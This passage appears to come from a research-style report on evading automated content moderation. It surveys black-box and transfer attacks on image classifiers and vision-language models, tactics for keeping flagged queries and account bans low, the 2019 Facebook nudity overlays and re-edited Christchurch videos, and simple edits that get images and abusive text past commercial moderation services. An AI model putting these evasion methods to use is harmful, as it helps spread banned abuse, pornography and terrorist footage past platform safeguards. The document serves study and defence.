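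Other score-based attacks use random search instead of estimating a gradient. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes how the attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the score of the correct category falls. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) made these changes in square patches at random positions. When any wrong label counted as success, their attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best comparable attack of the time. Because the method doesn't use gradients, flattening them does not stop it.

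Score-based attacks are still generally stronger than attacks that use only the predicted label, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). The operator can counter them by no longer returning scores, or by adding randomness to the model, which blurs the small score differences that the attack's estimates depend on.

### Working from the label alone

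The label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, so an attacker learns nothing from small changes to a clearly recognisable banned photo. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and gradually makes it more like the original photo while keeping the wrong label.

In each round, the attacker first shifts the image in a random direction that leaves it at the same distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. The attacker keeps the new image only if the classifier still mislabels it. The attacker also uses the sideways shifts to check the step length. Close to a nearly flat decision boundary, about half of these shifts should keep the wrong label, and if far fewer do, the step is too long.

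The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but the search was slow. It took an average of 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images on ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations. Most of the queries were used for the last refinements. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people clearly recognized as a cat but the classifier still labeled a Dalmatian.

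The attack also succeeded against defensive distillation, which had hidden the gradients that older methods relied on. Fooling a distilled digit classifier took perturbations only slightly larger than those needed for an ordinary one.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaces most of the random walk with an estimated direction. The attacker first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint between an image that gets the wrong label and one that gets the right label. They then test slightly different copies of that boundary image, about 100 in the first round. To approximate the gradient, they average the changes made to the copies, reversing the change for each copy that gets the right label. Finally, they take a step in the estimated direction, halving the step until the resulting image gets the wrong label, and search for the boundary again.

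On ImageNet, with any wrong label allowed, HopSkipJump's median L2 distance from the original image was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians were 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71 at the same query counts. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 9.75 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 6 levels out of 255, and 36.86 is equivalent to about 24. Obtaining a chosen label was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

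Randomness also interferes with attacks on hidden models. When the researchers tried HopSkipJump on a classifier that takes a vote over random variations of each input, the binary search could not converge on a boundary, so they had to make the search less precise.

Researchers continue to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods. Very small query budgets remain a problem. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that the usual starting directions are often far from the decision boundary and hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries.

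Nearly all of these counts measure how many queries it takes to find a small perturbation. The Boundary Attack starts with an input that already fools the classifier and uses its queries to make the change less visible. A sender who does not need to hide the change can stop much sooner, so published counts may well overstate how many queries that sender needs.

### What changes on a live platform

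A laboratory classifier responds to every query immediately and consistently, while a social network gives less feedback and gives it later.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, doubt that any security-critical system would reveal its scores. Even if one did, the filter would catch almost every upload from the usual score-based attacks, because they start from the banned input itself.

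Delay alone can rule out a long search. If each answer takes an hour and every query depends on the previous one, 10,000 queries take almost 14 months. An attacker can send each of HopSkipJump's batches of copies all at once, but has to send the tests in a binary search one at a time. Removals caused by a reviewer or a user's report also mislead an attacker trying to locate the classifier's boundary.

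Most importantly, a platform punishes people for the queries it catches. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query "flagged" if the classifier puts it in the forbidden category, whatever it really shows. They write the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c₁,

where c₀ is the small cost of any upload and c₁ is the extra cost of one that the filter catches. Earlier researchers had counted only the total.

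Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, and the platform closes an account after 10 flags. The attacker would use up 500 accounts, one for about every 20 posts, to alter a single picture. The same attack on a paid classification service would cost little. One commercial detector charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, so 10,000 queries would have cost $24.

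The proportions in this example are realistic. Debenedetti and colleagues ran six attacks on an ImageNet classifier and treated each picture's original category as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 or an L-infinity distance of 8 brightness levels. The last column shows the result of applying the example's ten-flag rule to their counts.

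| Attack | Distance | All queries | Flagged | Accounts at 10 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 385 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | 153 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 96 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 179 |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) | 25 |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every case, because an attacker who probes both sides of the classifier's boundary will be on the flagged side about half the time.

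### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

Debenedetti and colleagues then asked how far an attacker could reduce the flags. They took their answer from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because a broken egg can't be dropped again.

An attacker looking for a classifier's boundary can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more queries overall. Suppose there are 1,000 possible positions between an altered image that passes and the banned original. Binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the passing image towards the original may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Taking large steps until the first flag, and then small steps within the last interval,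 requires at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

These searches reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, depending on the attack. The stealthy version of RayS, which changes rectangular blocks of pixels together, needed between 103 and 181 flagged queries on three image tasks, less than half as many as the original. It needed only about two to three times as many queries in total. For the attacks that minimise L2 distance, the versions with the fewest flagged queries needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total as the originals.

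In the 500-account example, the reduction measured for OPT would cut the 5,000 flags to about 690, so the attacker would need 69 accounts instead of 500. But the number of harmless uploads would rise from 5,000 to about 1.8 million. X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day per account, so 69 accounts would need almost 11 days of continuous posting. The two-stage compromise would use about 123 accounts and 23,000 harmless uploads, which looks like the better choice.

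The researchers also tested RayS on 200 pictures with a commercial nudity detector. To get a picture past the detector with a change that was noticeable but left the content clear, the original attack needed 172 flagged queries and the stealthy version needed 79. The researchers compared these counts with Meta's published rules, under which a seventh violation brought a one-day restriction on posting and a tenth brought a 30-day restriction. An attacker who abandons each account after seven flags would use up 25 accounts per picture with the original attack and 12 with the stealthy version.

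The detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models. One likely reason is that image files store brightness in whole levels, while laboratory attacks often make changes smaller than one level.

The figures of 25 and 12 are the closest this literature comes to measuring how hard it is to evade a real platform, but they are estimates. The detector imposed no penalties, and the researchers inferred the relative penalties from public rules because platforms disclose little about how their filters work. They also did not consider a platform that looks for suspicious sequences of uploads. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of evasion research, objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

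Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that harmless queries use up an attacker's resources too. They consider a stealthy attack that sends a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. At ten flags per account, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker needs a new account each time they reach X's daily limit, the harmless queries use up about 400.

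Their method takes into account how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than a harmless one. If it is c times as bad, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the passing image to the flagged one. If c is 1, that is the midpoint, as in binary search. If c is 4, it is a fifth of the way, and if c is very large, the search becomes the one-egg method. The researchers also move the batch of test copies from the boundary further into the region that passes, so that fewer of them are flagged.

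How much this helps depends on how much more a flagged query costs than a harmless one. At the same total cost, with flagged queries twice as expensive, it reduced HopSkipJump's median L2 distance on one network only from 2.24 to 2.13. With flagged queries 1,000 times as expensive, the distance fell from 23.72 to 12.28. The budget in the second case would cover 250,000 harmless queries or 250 flagged ones, and the resulting change was still around 8 brightness levels per value. Under realistic penalties, the attacker gets a cruder perturbation for the money, although that may be all a spammer needs.

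### Transfer between large vision-language models

High penalties for flagged queries make transfer more attractive, because the attacker develops the attack on their own computer. Recent research has concentrated on large vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their main models secret, but similar open models are available as substitutes.

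An attack seems to transfer better when the substitute model closely resembles the target. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that altered images worked surprisingly well on OpenAI's GPT models but had limited success on Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's models convert pictures into numbers in much the same way as CLIP, a widely used open model. They infer this from the attack results, and nobody outside the company can easily check it. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.4, likewise finds plain transfer less effective on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to commercial models differing more from the substitute.

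Published success rates vary widely. *A frustratingly simple yet highly effective attack baseline*, a 2025 paper cited in *SGHA-Attack* (2026), claims in its full title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows newer models making the same mistakes. In one example, models from three companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5) all describe the same altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

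An attacker can also combine transfer with queries, using the substitute to find a good starting point and the target's answers to correct it. On Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* reports success rates of 26.3% for its query-based attack alone, 57.9% for transfer alone and 71.9% for the two together. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that an attack using 20 substitutes changed the top label that a commercial image-labelling service gave to 91% of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

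At 2.9 queries per picture, the attacker in the earlier example would need at most one account instead of 500. But any new top label counted as a success in that test, even one close in meaning to the old label. A moderation filter checks only whether a picture belongs to a forbidden category, and the attacker has to change that result. The experiments on vision-language models mostly measure whether a model misdescribes a picture, so their success rates don't directly apply to a platform's filters.

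## What happened at Facebook in 2019

In 2019 people got banned pictures and videos past Facebook's automated systems with edits that required no technical skill. Some laid dots or grids over nude photos to evade the nudity classifiers. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, others kept uploading altered copies of the video, and many of these got past media matching. Neither Facebook nor the journalists who covered these cases mention anyone computing a gradient or training a substitute model.

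### Dots and grids over nude photos

Little public information exists about the overlays, and no success rate appears to have been published. The Hustle described them briefly in a July 2020 newsletter item, *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn*. It reported that in 2019 users could get a photo past Facebook's classifier by covering the skin with dots or a grid, and that they switched to other shapes and patterns when Facebook caught on. The Hustle named no source and did not say how many people did this or how long each pattern worked.

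Facebook came closest to discussing such tricks in a 2019 Wall Street Journal article that Business Standard republished. A company spokesman said that Facebook knew users were trying to fool its image recognition, often to sell drugs or guns in groups and adverts, and that most of their methods were rudimentary. The article does not mention nudity. It also treats image recognition and "image and video content matching" as the same thing, so it is unclear which kind of system the sellers were trying to beat.

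The article also describes a case from 2018 that resembles the overlays. Engineers at ZeroFOX, a security start-up, found a fake profile of a well-known person whose photo had tiny white dots across the face. They suspected that someone had added the dots to get past a filter for celebrity impersonation.

A small experiment at Purdue University provides better evidence that drawn patterns can fool a classifier. In *Detecting and Segmenting Adversarial Graphics Patterns from Images*, Qu and Chan (2021) added random patterns to ImageNet photos, covering less than 4% of each picture. The accuracy of ResNet-101, a large image classifier, fell from 76.9% to 54.6%, and that of MobileNet-v3, a smaller one, fell from 72.1% to 41.8%.

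Qu and Chan call this a toy example, and it cannot be used to estimate a success rate at Facebook because a wrong ImageNet label would not always change a nudity filter's decision. But random patterns are a weak attack, and an attacker who keeps only the patterns that work should do better.

A dot or a line completely replaces the pixels under it and adds edges and shapes that the classifier has probably never seen on skin. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the arithmetic of tiny perturbations, in which random changes nearly cancel out. In 100 images that Qu and Chan downloaded from popular social networks, the added patterns covered about 0.1% to 25% of the picture, mostly towards the lower end.

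The Hustle does not explain how Facebook reacted to the dots. Facebook could have collected dotted photos and trained the classifier on them, but this may do little to help it classify photos with stripes or stickers. Qu and Chan doubt that a platform could train its classifiers on every possible pattern. They propose a separate program that finds and masks the pattern before the classifier processes the photo.

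Users may also have found new patterns with few removals per person. Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many accounts an attacker would use up in altering one picture, and their attacker had to start again with the next picture. But a pattern of dots that works on many photos has to be found only once. If 50 people each try a different pattern, each risks a single removal, and everyone else can copy whatever stays up. There is no record of whether Facebook's users worked this way.

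Platforms still faced altered images several years later. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, introduces a set of test images that imitate the ways people obscure banned pictures.

### What the nudity figures can show

Facebook's prevalence figures limit how common the overlays can have been on its main site. *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards*, by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president for integrity, presented its third enforcement report, which covers the last quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2019. Facebook estimated that 11 to 14 of every 10,000 content views were of material that broke its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity.

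The figure comes from a reviewed sample of views, so it can include photos that fooled the classifier, as long as reviewers recognise what is under the dots. If they do, altered nude photos made up at most 14 in 10,000 views. The share was presumably far smaller, because the figure also includes unaltered photos that the classifier missed and violating posts that people saw before Facebook removed them.

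The estimate cannot show whether evasion was rising or falling. Suppose the true figure was 12.5 views in 10,000 and a tenth of those were of photos with overlays. If views of such photos doubled, the total would rise to 13.75, which is still within the published range. Facebook also does not break the figure down by whether someone had altered the image.

Prevalence also gives little weight to photos that few people see. A nude picture on a small private account might get 40 views, while a viral post can get a million. The periods may not match either, because The Hustle says only that the overlays worked in 2019, and the third report covers just the first three months of that year.

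The nudity estimate is for Facebook, but the overlays may have been used on Instagram. The Hustle jokes about people who want to show nudes to the followers of their "finsta", a second and usually private Instagram account. The company first published enforcement data for Instagram that November, and adult nudity was not among the four policy areas covered (Rosen, 2019, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*). If most of the overlays were on Instagram, the Facebook estimate has almost no bearing on them.

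The November post gives counts of the posts Facebook acted on for drugs and guns, the goods the spokesman had mentioned. The percentages in brackets are the proactive rates.

| Posts on Facebook offering | First quarter of 2019 | Third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 841,000 (84.4%) | 4.4 million (97.6%) |
| Firearms | 609,000 (69.9%) | 2.3 million (93.8%) |

Detection probably improved, since Facebook found far more posts and relied less on user reports. But neither measure includes disguised adverts that nobody noticed. Prevalence could have reflected them, but violating views were so rare in these areas that Facebook's samples often contained too few for an estimate, and sometimes none. The company therefore gave only an upper limit of 4 views in 10,000. Evasion could have doubled within that limit without anyone outside the company noticing.

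The counts also depend on the company's own record-keeping. Facebook originally reported about 900,000 drug posts and 670,000 firearm posts for the first quarter of 2019, but lowered both figures after finding in July that its systems had logged some actions incorrectly.

### The Christchurch live broadcast

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook from a helmet camera. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* gave Facebook's account within days. Facebook counted fewer than 200 views during the broadcast, and none of those viewers reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the video began, 12 minutes after the roughly 17-minute broadcast ended. Facebook removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

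Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. Rosen explained that the classifiers need many thousands of examples to learn to recognize a type of content, and that footage of this kind was rare. The spokesman in the Wall Street Journal article said that the system for detecting terrorist content had been trained on videos filmed by a third person, whereas this one showed the attack from the gunman's point of view.

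This was a false negative but not an evasion attack. Nobody had altered the video to lower its score, and nothing suggests that the gunman chose the camera angle with a classifier in mind. In the notation used earlier, d was zero and s(x) was below θ from the start.

A lower threshold might have caught the broadcast, but it could also have flagged live streams of shooting games, which look similar. Rosen warned that reviewers could miss real emergencies if the system flagged thousands of these streams.

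The procedure for user reports also had a gap. Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently ended videos only when they were for suicide. People reported the Christchurch video for other reasons, so those reports did not get priority. Facebook said it would reconsider which categories should qualify.

More training examples would address the classifier's failure directly. Solon's September 2019 NBC News report, *Six months after Christchurch shootings, videos of attack are still on Facebook*, describes Facebook's plan to work with law enforcement agencies to train its systems to recognise videos of violent events. The company's researchers were also looking for ways to use fewer labelled examples. *Advancing self-supervision, CV, NLP to keep our platforms safe* (Auli, Feiszli and colleagues, 2019) reports that some language classifiers reached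 similar accuracy with a tenth of the usual data after first learning to fill in missing words.

That result was for text, and Auli and colleagues considered finding violations in video "orders of magnitude harder" than in photos, because software has to handle many frames, motion and sound. Manohar Paluri, Facebook's director of AI and a co-author of the post, talked that spring about "violent videos that evade our systems", according to VentureBeat. People in the industry often use "evade" loosely like this, for any violating video that a classifier misses.

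### Copies that media matching missed

Once Facebook had the video, it could use media matching to find copies and no longer needed a classifier to work out what an upload showed. A match was enough to show that an upload broke the rules, because Facebook had banned the video outright, even for people who shared it to raise awareness or used an excerpt in a news report.

In general terms, write h(x) for the fingerprint of an upload, a short code computed from its content, and g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the stored fingerprints of banned videos. The system blocks the upload if

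distance(h(x), gᵢ) ≤ τ for at least one i,

where τ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. To get through, a copy must differ by more than τ from every stored fingerprint. A larger τ catches more altered copies but also blocks more unrelated videos. Operators can instead keep τ small and store a new fingerprint for each altered version they find.

In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, about 14 per second, and removed roughly 300,000 more after people had posted them, so about 20% of the copies it caught had passed the upload check. Neither number includes copies that nobody found, so the true share that got through must be higher. Some of the 300,000 may have been posted before Facebook had any fingerprint to compare them with, in which case the matching was not at fault.

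Rosen gives view counts only for the original video. The number of people who saw the 300,000 copies is unknown. Facebook estimated the prevalence of terrorist propaganda that quarter at fewer than 3 in 10,000 views, but this figure probably leaves out the Christchurch video, because its measurements of such propaganda then covered only al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates.

Rosen blamed the misses on the number of different versions in circulation. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some came from what he called a "core community of bad actors", who kept re-editing the video to defeat detection. These edits were evasion attacks, although they targeted a matching system rather than a classifier. At least one user of 8chan, an anonymous message board, had linked to a copy on a file-sharing site before Facebook knew of the attack. Facebook could trace many later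 copies to that post through details such as a bookmarks toolbar visible in the screen recording.

Other people changed the video without meaning to evade detection. Some filmed a television or computer screen with a phone and sent the result to a friend. Websites cut and re-recorded the footage in their own formats to attract traffic. Television channels broadcast parts of it, which gave viewers more to film. Some people shared it out of curiosity, and others to condemn the violence. Rosen wrote that official ISIS propaganda had been easier to match because large media organisations did not rebroadcast it and few people outside a core of followers passed it on.

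Rosen does not say how many of the 800 versions, or of the 300,000 copies, were deliberate attempts to evade detection. Matching software cannot separate these from accidental variants, because it measures only how far a copy is from the stored fingerprints. Someone who filmed a television will not make a new version because Facebook has blocked the old one, so storing fingerprints will eventually deal with most accidental variants. But a person who edits the video to get it past the system can respond to each new fingerprint with another edit.

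Each fingerprint can still match many copies. If the 1.5 million copies had been spread evenly over 800 versions, there would have been nearly 1,900 of each. The distribution was surely uneven, with a few versions accounting for most uploads and many rare ones that took longer to find.

Six months later, a Facebook spokeswoman told Solon that the company could automatically detect more than 900 versions. But NBC News had seen more than a dozen videos on the site that showed the attack, and many had been there since the week it happened. Eric Feinberg, whose company Gipec had found them, said his software had identified 300 to 400 versions on Facebook and Instagram over the six months. When NBC News sent Facebook links to two of the videos, the company removed them and added them to its database.

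Facebook had automatically put a warning about violent content on some of these clips but had not deleted them, so anyone could still watch them. Its systems had apparently detected the violence without identifying the clips as the banned video.

Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) found eight copies of the video still up after a year, all apparently online since shortly after the attack and two of them behind a warning. Facebook reported that it had by then removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack. Neither search was systematic, so eight and a dozen are minimum counts, but they show that some edited copies survived long after Facebook had put great effort into finding this video.

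### Matching the soundtrack

While the copies were spreading, Facebook also used an experimental system that compared sound. According to Rosen, it was meant for videos that had changed too much for visual matching but still had the same soundtrack. A phone pointed at a television, for example, records the picture at an angle, with glare, a frame around the screen and part of the room. These changes can make the visual fingerprint very different from the original, but the phone's microphone picks up much the same sound.

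If the system blocks an upload when either the picture or the sound matches, a copy has to differ in both to get through. This should help a great deal with accidental copies, because few people who film a screen also replace the sound. However, Rosen does not report how many copies the audio system caught, so its contribution to the 1.5 million removals is unknown.

Audio matching is probably less reliable against deliberate editing. One of the clips that Tech Transparency Project found was in black and white, which doesn't affect the sound, but at least one was sped up and some had added music, which both change the soundtrack. Those two edits may explain why the clips survived, but nobody has published a test of Facebook's system on them.

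### Facebook's AI Red Team

The Hustle presents Facebook's AI Red Team as the company's response to the nudity overlays. A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Most public information about Facebook's team comes from its members' biographies and a talk by Cristian Canton Ferrer, who managed it.

The biographies suggest that nudity was at most a small part of the work. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton* describes a team concerned with weaknesses in AI and the misuse of AI, in connection with misinformation and election interference. Canton had previously managed teams that detected objectionable and harmful content. The Hustle predicted that the team would spend most of its time on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people. Stefan Hermanek, the product manager, had a broader role. According to RSA Conference's *Stefan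 Hermanek*, he worked on finding, measuring and improving the robustness of Facebook's "integrity systems", which enforce its rules.

Joanna Bitton, an original member, wrote AugLy, a library of programs that alter audio, images, text and video. InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton* lists bypassing classifiers among AugLy's uses. A defender can use such a tool to make altered copies of a banned image and see which ones the system misses, without waiting for users to upload them.

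Canton Ferrer, in *Abuses and misuses of AI*, a set of slides from 2020 or later, explains how the team chose what to test. It estimated the risk of an attack as

risk = severity × likelihood.

Severity includes harm to people, leaked data, financial loss and the cost of repair. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could discover the attack, how much it would cost to carry out and how motivated people are to try it. Overlaying dots on a nude photo is a very likely attack because it is free and many users have a motive, but a single photo does limited damage. Altered copies of the Christchurch video were both likely and severe.

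The team also held what Canton Ferrer calls "risk-a-thons". For deepfake detectors, he lists attacks with computed noise, make-up, scarves and hats, and tests on people with burns or skin conditions such as vitiligo. Some of these involve no deliberate evasion. A detector that fails on people with vitiligo has a gap in its training, much as Facebook's classifiers did with first-person footage.

One slide gives "a first (real) example", in which a system rates an item as objectionable with 99% confidence and then as safe with 95% confidence. The captions do not name the system or explain what changed, so there is no good reason to link the example to the nudity overlays.

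For attacks that a company cannot prevent, Canton Ferrer recommends defences that can learn quickly from even a few new altered samples. This suits a platform whose users keep changing patterns, because waiting for thousands of examples gives each new pattern time to spread. He left building defences to a separate "blue team", although Hermanek's job description suggests the division was not strict.

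Some of Facebook's research in this area was public. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues, including Canton, tested classifiers that combine an image with its text. They assumed an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, which they considered more realistic than full knowledge or none. But the team does not appear to have published measurements of how well Facebook's live filters withstood its attacks.

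### Automated enforcement since 2019

In the second quarter of 2019, Facebook began removing some hate speech automatically. Previously, it had sent everything its systems found to reviewers. Automatic removal applied only to posts that were identical or nearly identical to something reviewers had already removed, or that closely matched a common form of attack. Other suspected posts still went to reviewers. Under such a rule, a slightly edited post may avoid automatic removal but still be sent for review.

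In a post about its Covid-19 enforcement, Facebook (2020) conceded that because these problems are adversarial, "the work will never be done".

The higher thresholds that Zuckerberg announced for Meta in January 2025 should make evasion easier. The newer AI systems that Meta has tested may be harder to fool with a grid if they are better at recognizing what a picture shows, but the company's published test results do not establish whether they are harder to fool.

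The nudity pages of Meta's regular *Community Standards Enforcement Report* cover prevalence, content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. None of these categories separates altered images from unaltered ones, so outsiders still cannot tell how often an overlay works.

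## How commercial moderation services respond to altered images and text

Anyone can test the moderation services that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies offer, whereas outsiders cannot measure how Facebook's filters respond to altered uploads. A customer sends an image or message through an API, an interface for automated requests, and receives a list of categories with a score or rating for each. Many of the tests use only edits that a photo app or keyboard can make, without gradients or substitute models.

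### Why ordinary edits can change a decision

A classifier's scores are reliable only for inputs that resemble its training examples, and most photos in a training set have natural colours and little noise. Turning a photo into a negative keeps every outline, so people can still recognise the scene, but skin turns bluish and shadows turn white. A classifier that relies partly on skin colour loses that evidence in a negative, and also in greyscale, which removes all colour.

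Random noise adds false edges all over a photo, and the first layer of an image network typically responds to edges. This matters more than whether the noise happens to push the score up or down. In the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels, random changes of a fifth of the brightness range, 20 times the limit in that example, would typically move the score by only 0.01 × 0.2 × √10,000 = 0.2. The banned photo scored 0.8, so noise would get it through about once in 30,000 attempts. Commercial services miss noisy photos far more often, which suggests that the noise hides features the networks depend on.

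A moderation filter scores an image by the signs of a violation it finds, so an edit that hides those signs will usually lower the score. However, an image that is merely unfamiliar will not necessarily look harmless to a classifier.

A spelling change that readers hardly notice can alter a text classifier's input enough to mislead it. Before the classifier runs, software splits each message into words or smaller pieces, called tokens. It may have a single token for "idiot" but split "idi0t" into "idi", "0" and "t", a sequence that was probably rare in the abusive messages the model learned from.

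Padding an abusive message with friendly words dilutes its score. Suppose a crude filter scores each word, averages the scores and removes any message with an average above 0.7. A message of two abusive words scoring 0.9 each averages 0.9 and is removed. Adding two friendly words scoring 0.1 each lowers the average to 0.5, so the message stays up with the insult intact.

### Face detection and cloud services, 2016 to 2019

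An early outside test of a classifier on Facebook involved face detection rather than moderation. In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) tested whether people could keep Facebook from finding their faces in photos. They took 100 photos of celebrities, applied a range of filters at increasing strengths, and uploaded more than 19,000 images through test accounts that Facebook provides for app developers. In the unaltered photos, the detector really missed only one face.

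Facebook's face detector found about a fifth of the faces at the strongest noise setting and 17% after the heaviest JPEG compression. A black bar across the eyes reduced detection to 21% and a white bar to 2%, possibly because detectors rely on the dark shadows around the eyes. People struggled to find faces in nearly black photos, but Facebook still found 94% of them. Wilber and colleagues therefore distinguished filters that make faces harder for people to see from those that make faces harder for the machine to detect, since only the second kind is useful for evasion.

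Three years later Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested commercial image-screening services. They collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians, whom some of the services flag as politically sensitive. They altered the images that a service clearly flagged and sent them back. The table shows the results for pornography. The last two columns give the share of flagged images that passed after the edit.

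| Service | Flagged unaltered, of 100 | Passed in greyscale | Passed with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 95 | 0% | 2% |
| Google | 90 | 4% | 54% |
| Amazon | 84 | 11% | 46% |
| Alibaba | 67 | 0% | 3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 54 | 22% | 56% |

Azure missed nearly half of the unaltered pornographic images, and Alibaba missed a third. Adding noise hardly affected Alibaba's decisions on the rest, so a service's accuracy on unaltered images is a poor predictor of its robustness.

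The two Chinese services did much worse on violence. Baidu flagged only 32 of the 100 violent images, and 84% of those escaped detection in greyscale. Li and colleagues suspect that companies have different priorities, and that Chinese ones face stricter censorship of pornography.

Li and colleagues also report success rates of 100% for ordinary edits on nearly every service. These rates should be read with caution, because the researchers kept adding specks or brightness to each image until it passed, and some of the brightened images had lost much of their quality by then. An edit's usefulness also depends on what the sender needs to show. Reducing pictures to pure black and white pixels got 90% to 100% of those showing politicians past the three services that screen for them, and the faces remained easy to recognise. The same edit got most of the pornography through, but it obscured much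 of what the pictures showed.

### Altered images that people had posted

To study evasion outside the laboratory, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, downloaded about four million images from two Chinese sites, the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblog Sina Weibo. More than 4,000 of the images were pornographic advertisements with plainly visible alterations.

The researchers found these images by looking for features that the advertisers had to keep. An advertisement needs a link, an account name or a QR code so that customers can respond, and enough of the picture must stay clear to attract them. The researchers' program therefore kept only images containing text or a QR code, cut out each person in them, and ran a detector for explicit content on that part alone. If the detector found any, the program sent the whole image to four established detectors, from Google, Baidu,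 Yahoo and Clarifai. An image counted as evasive if at least one of the four missed it.

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the collected images. This figure overstates how well the alterations worked, because the collection left out every altered image that all four had caught, as well as anything the two sites had removed before the researchers arrived. Even so, well over a thousand images got past four separately built detectors.

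In slides about the work, Yuan and colleagues list noise, transparent boxes, unusual shapes and changed colours among the alterations. Other images were blurred, or in greyscale, which removes the skin colour that many detectors use. Because Yahoo's detector was open to inspection, the researchers could see that the alterations badly degraded the edge features its first layer computes.

None of these alterations required a model of the target. The dots and grids that users reportedly drew over nude photos on Facebook are the same kind of alteration, but the advertisers had a stronger motive than most of those users. The advertisers also disguised their contact details with slang, emoji and characters that sound like the intended ones, apparently to prevent text-recognition software from reading them in images.

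### Misspelled and padded text

In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues reported that misspelling abusive words, or putting punctuation between their letters, lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective service gave to comments. A year later, *All You Need Is "Love"*, by Gröndahl and colleagues, tested seven hate-speech models with typos, changed word boundaries and added harmless words. These edits could fool all seven models, and a combination of them also worked against Perspective. Models that processed text character by character resisted the edits better than those that processed whole words. That fits the explanation given earlier, since a typo changes one character but can turn the whole word into something the model has never seen.

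These results describe systems that are eight or nine years old. Newer language models have been trained on enormous amounts of misspelled text, so a single typo should affect them less. But Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, cite recent work, including *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), in which typographic tricks still got text past deployed moderation systems. They also note that most evaluations of commercial services have covered text, and that the response of image services to simple edits has been studied much less.

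### Three image services in 2026

Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. OpenAI describes its service as built on GPT-4o, a general model that handles both text and images. Amazon and Google do not disclose enough to show how their services work. The researchers asked, among other things, whether services built on such general models are harder to fool than older classifiers trained for a single task.

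The researchers used seven edits. Three were fixed edits that made the image greyscale, turned it into a colour negative, or swapped its red, green and blue channels. The other four added one of two kinds of blur or two kinds of noise, which could vary in strength. The researchers did not adjust any edit based on a service's output for a particular image.

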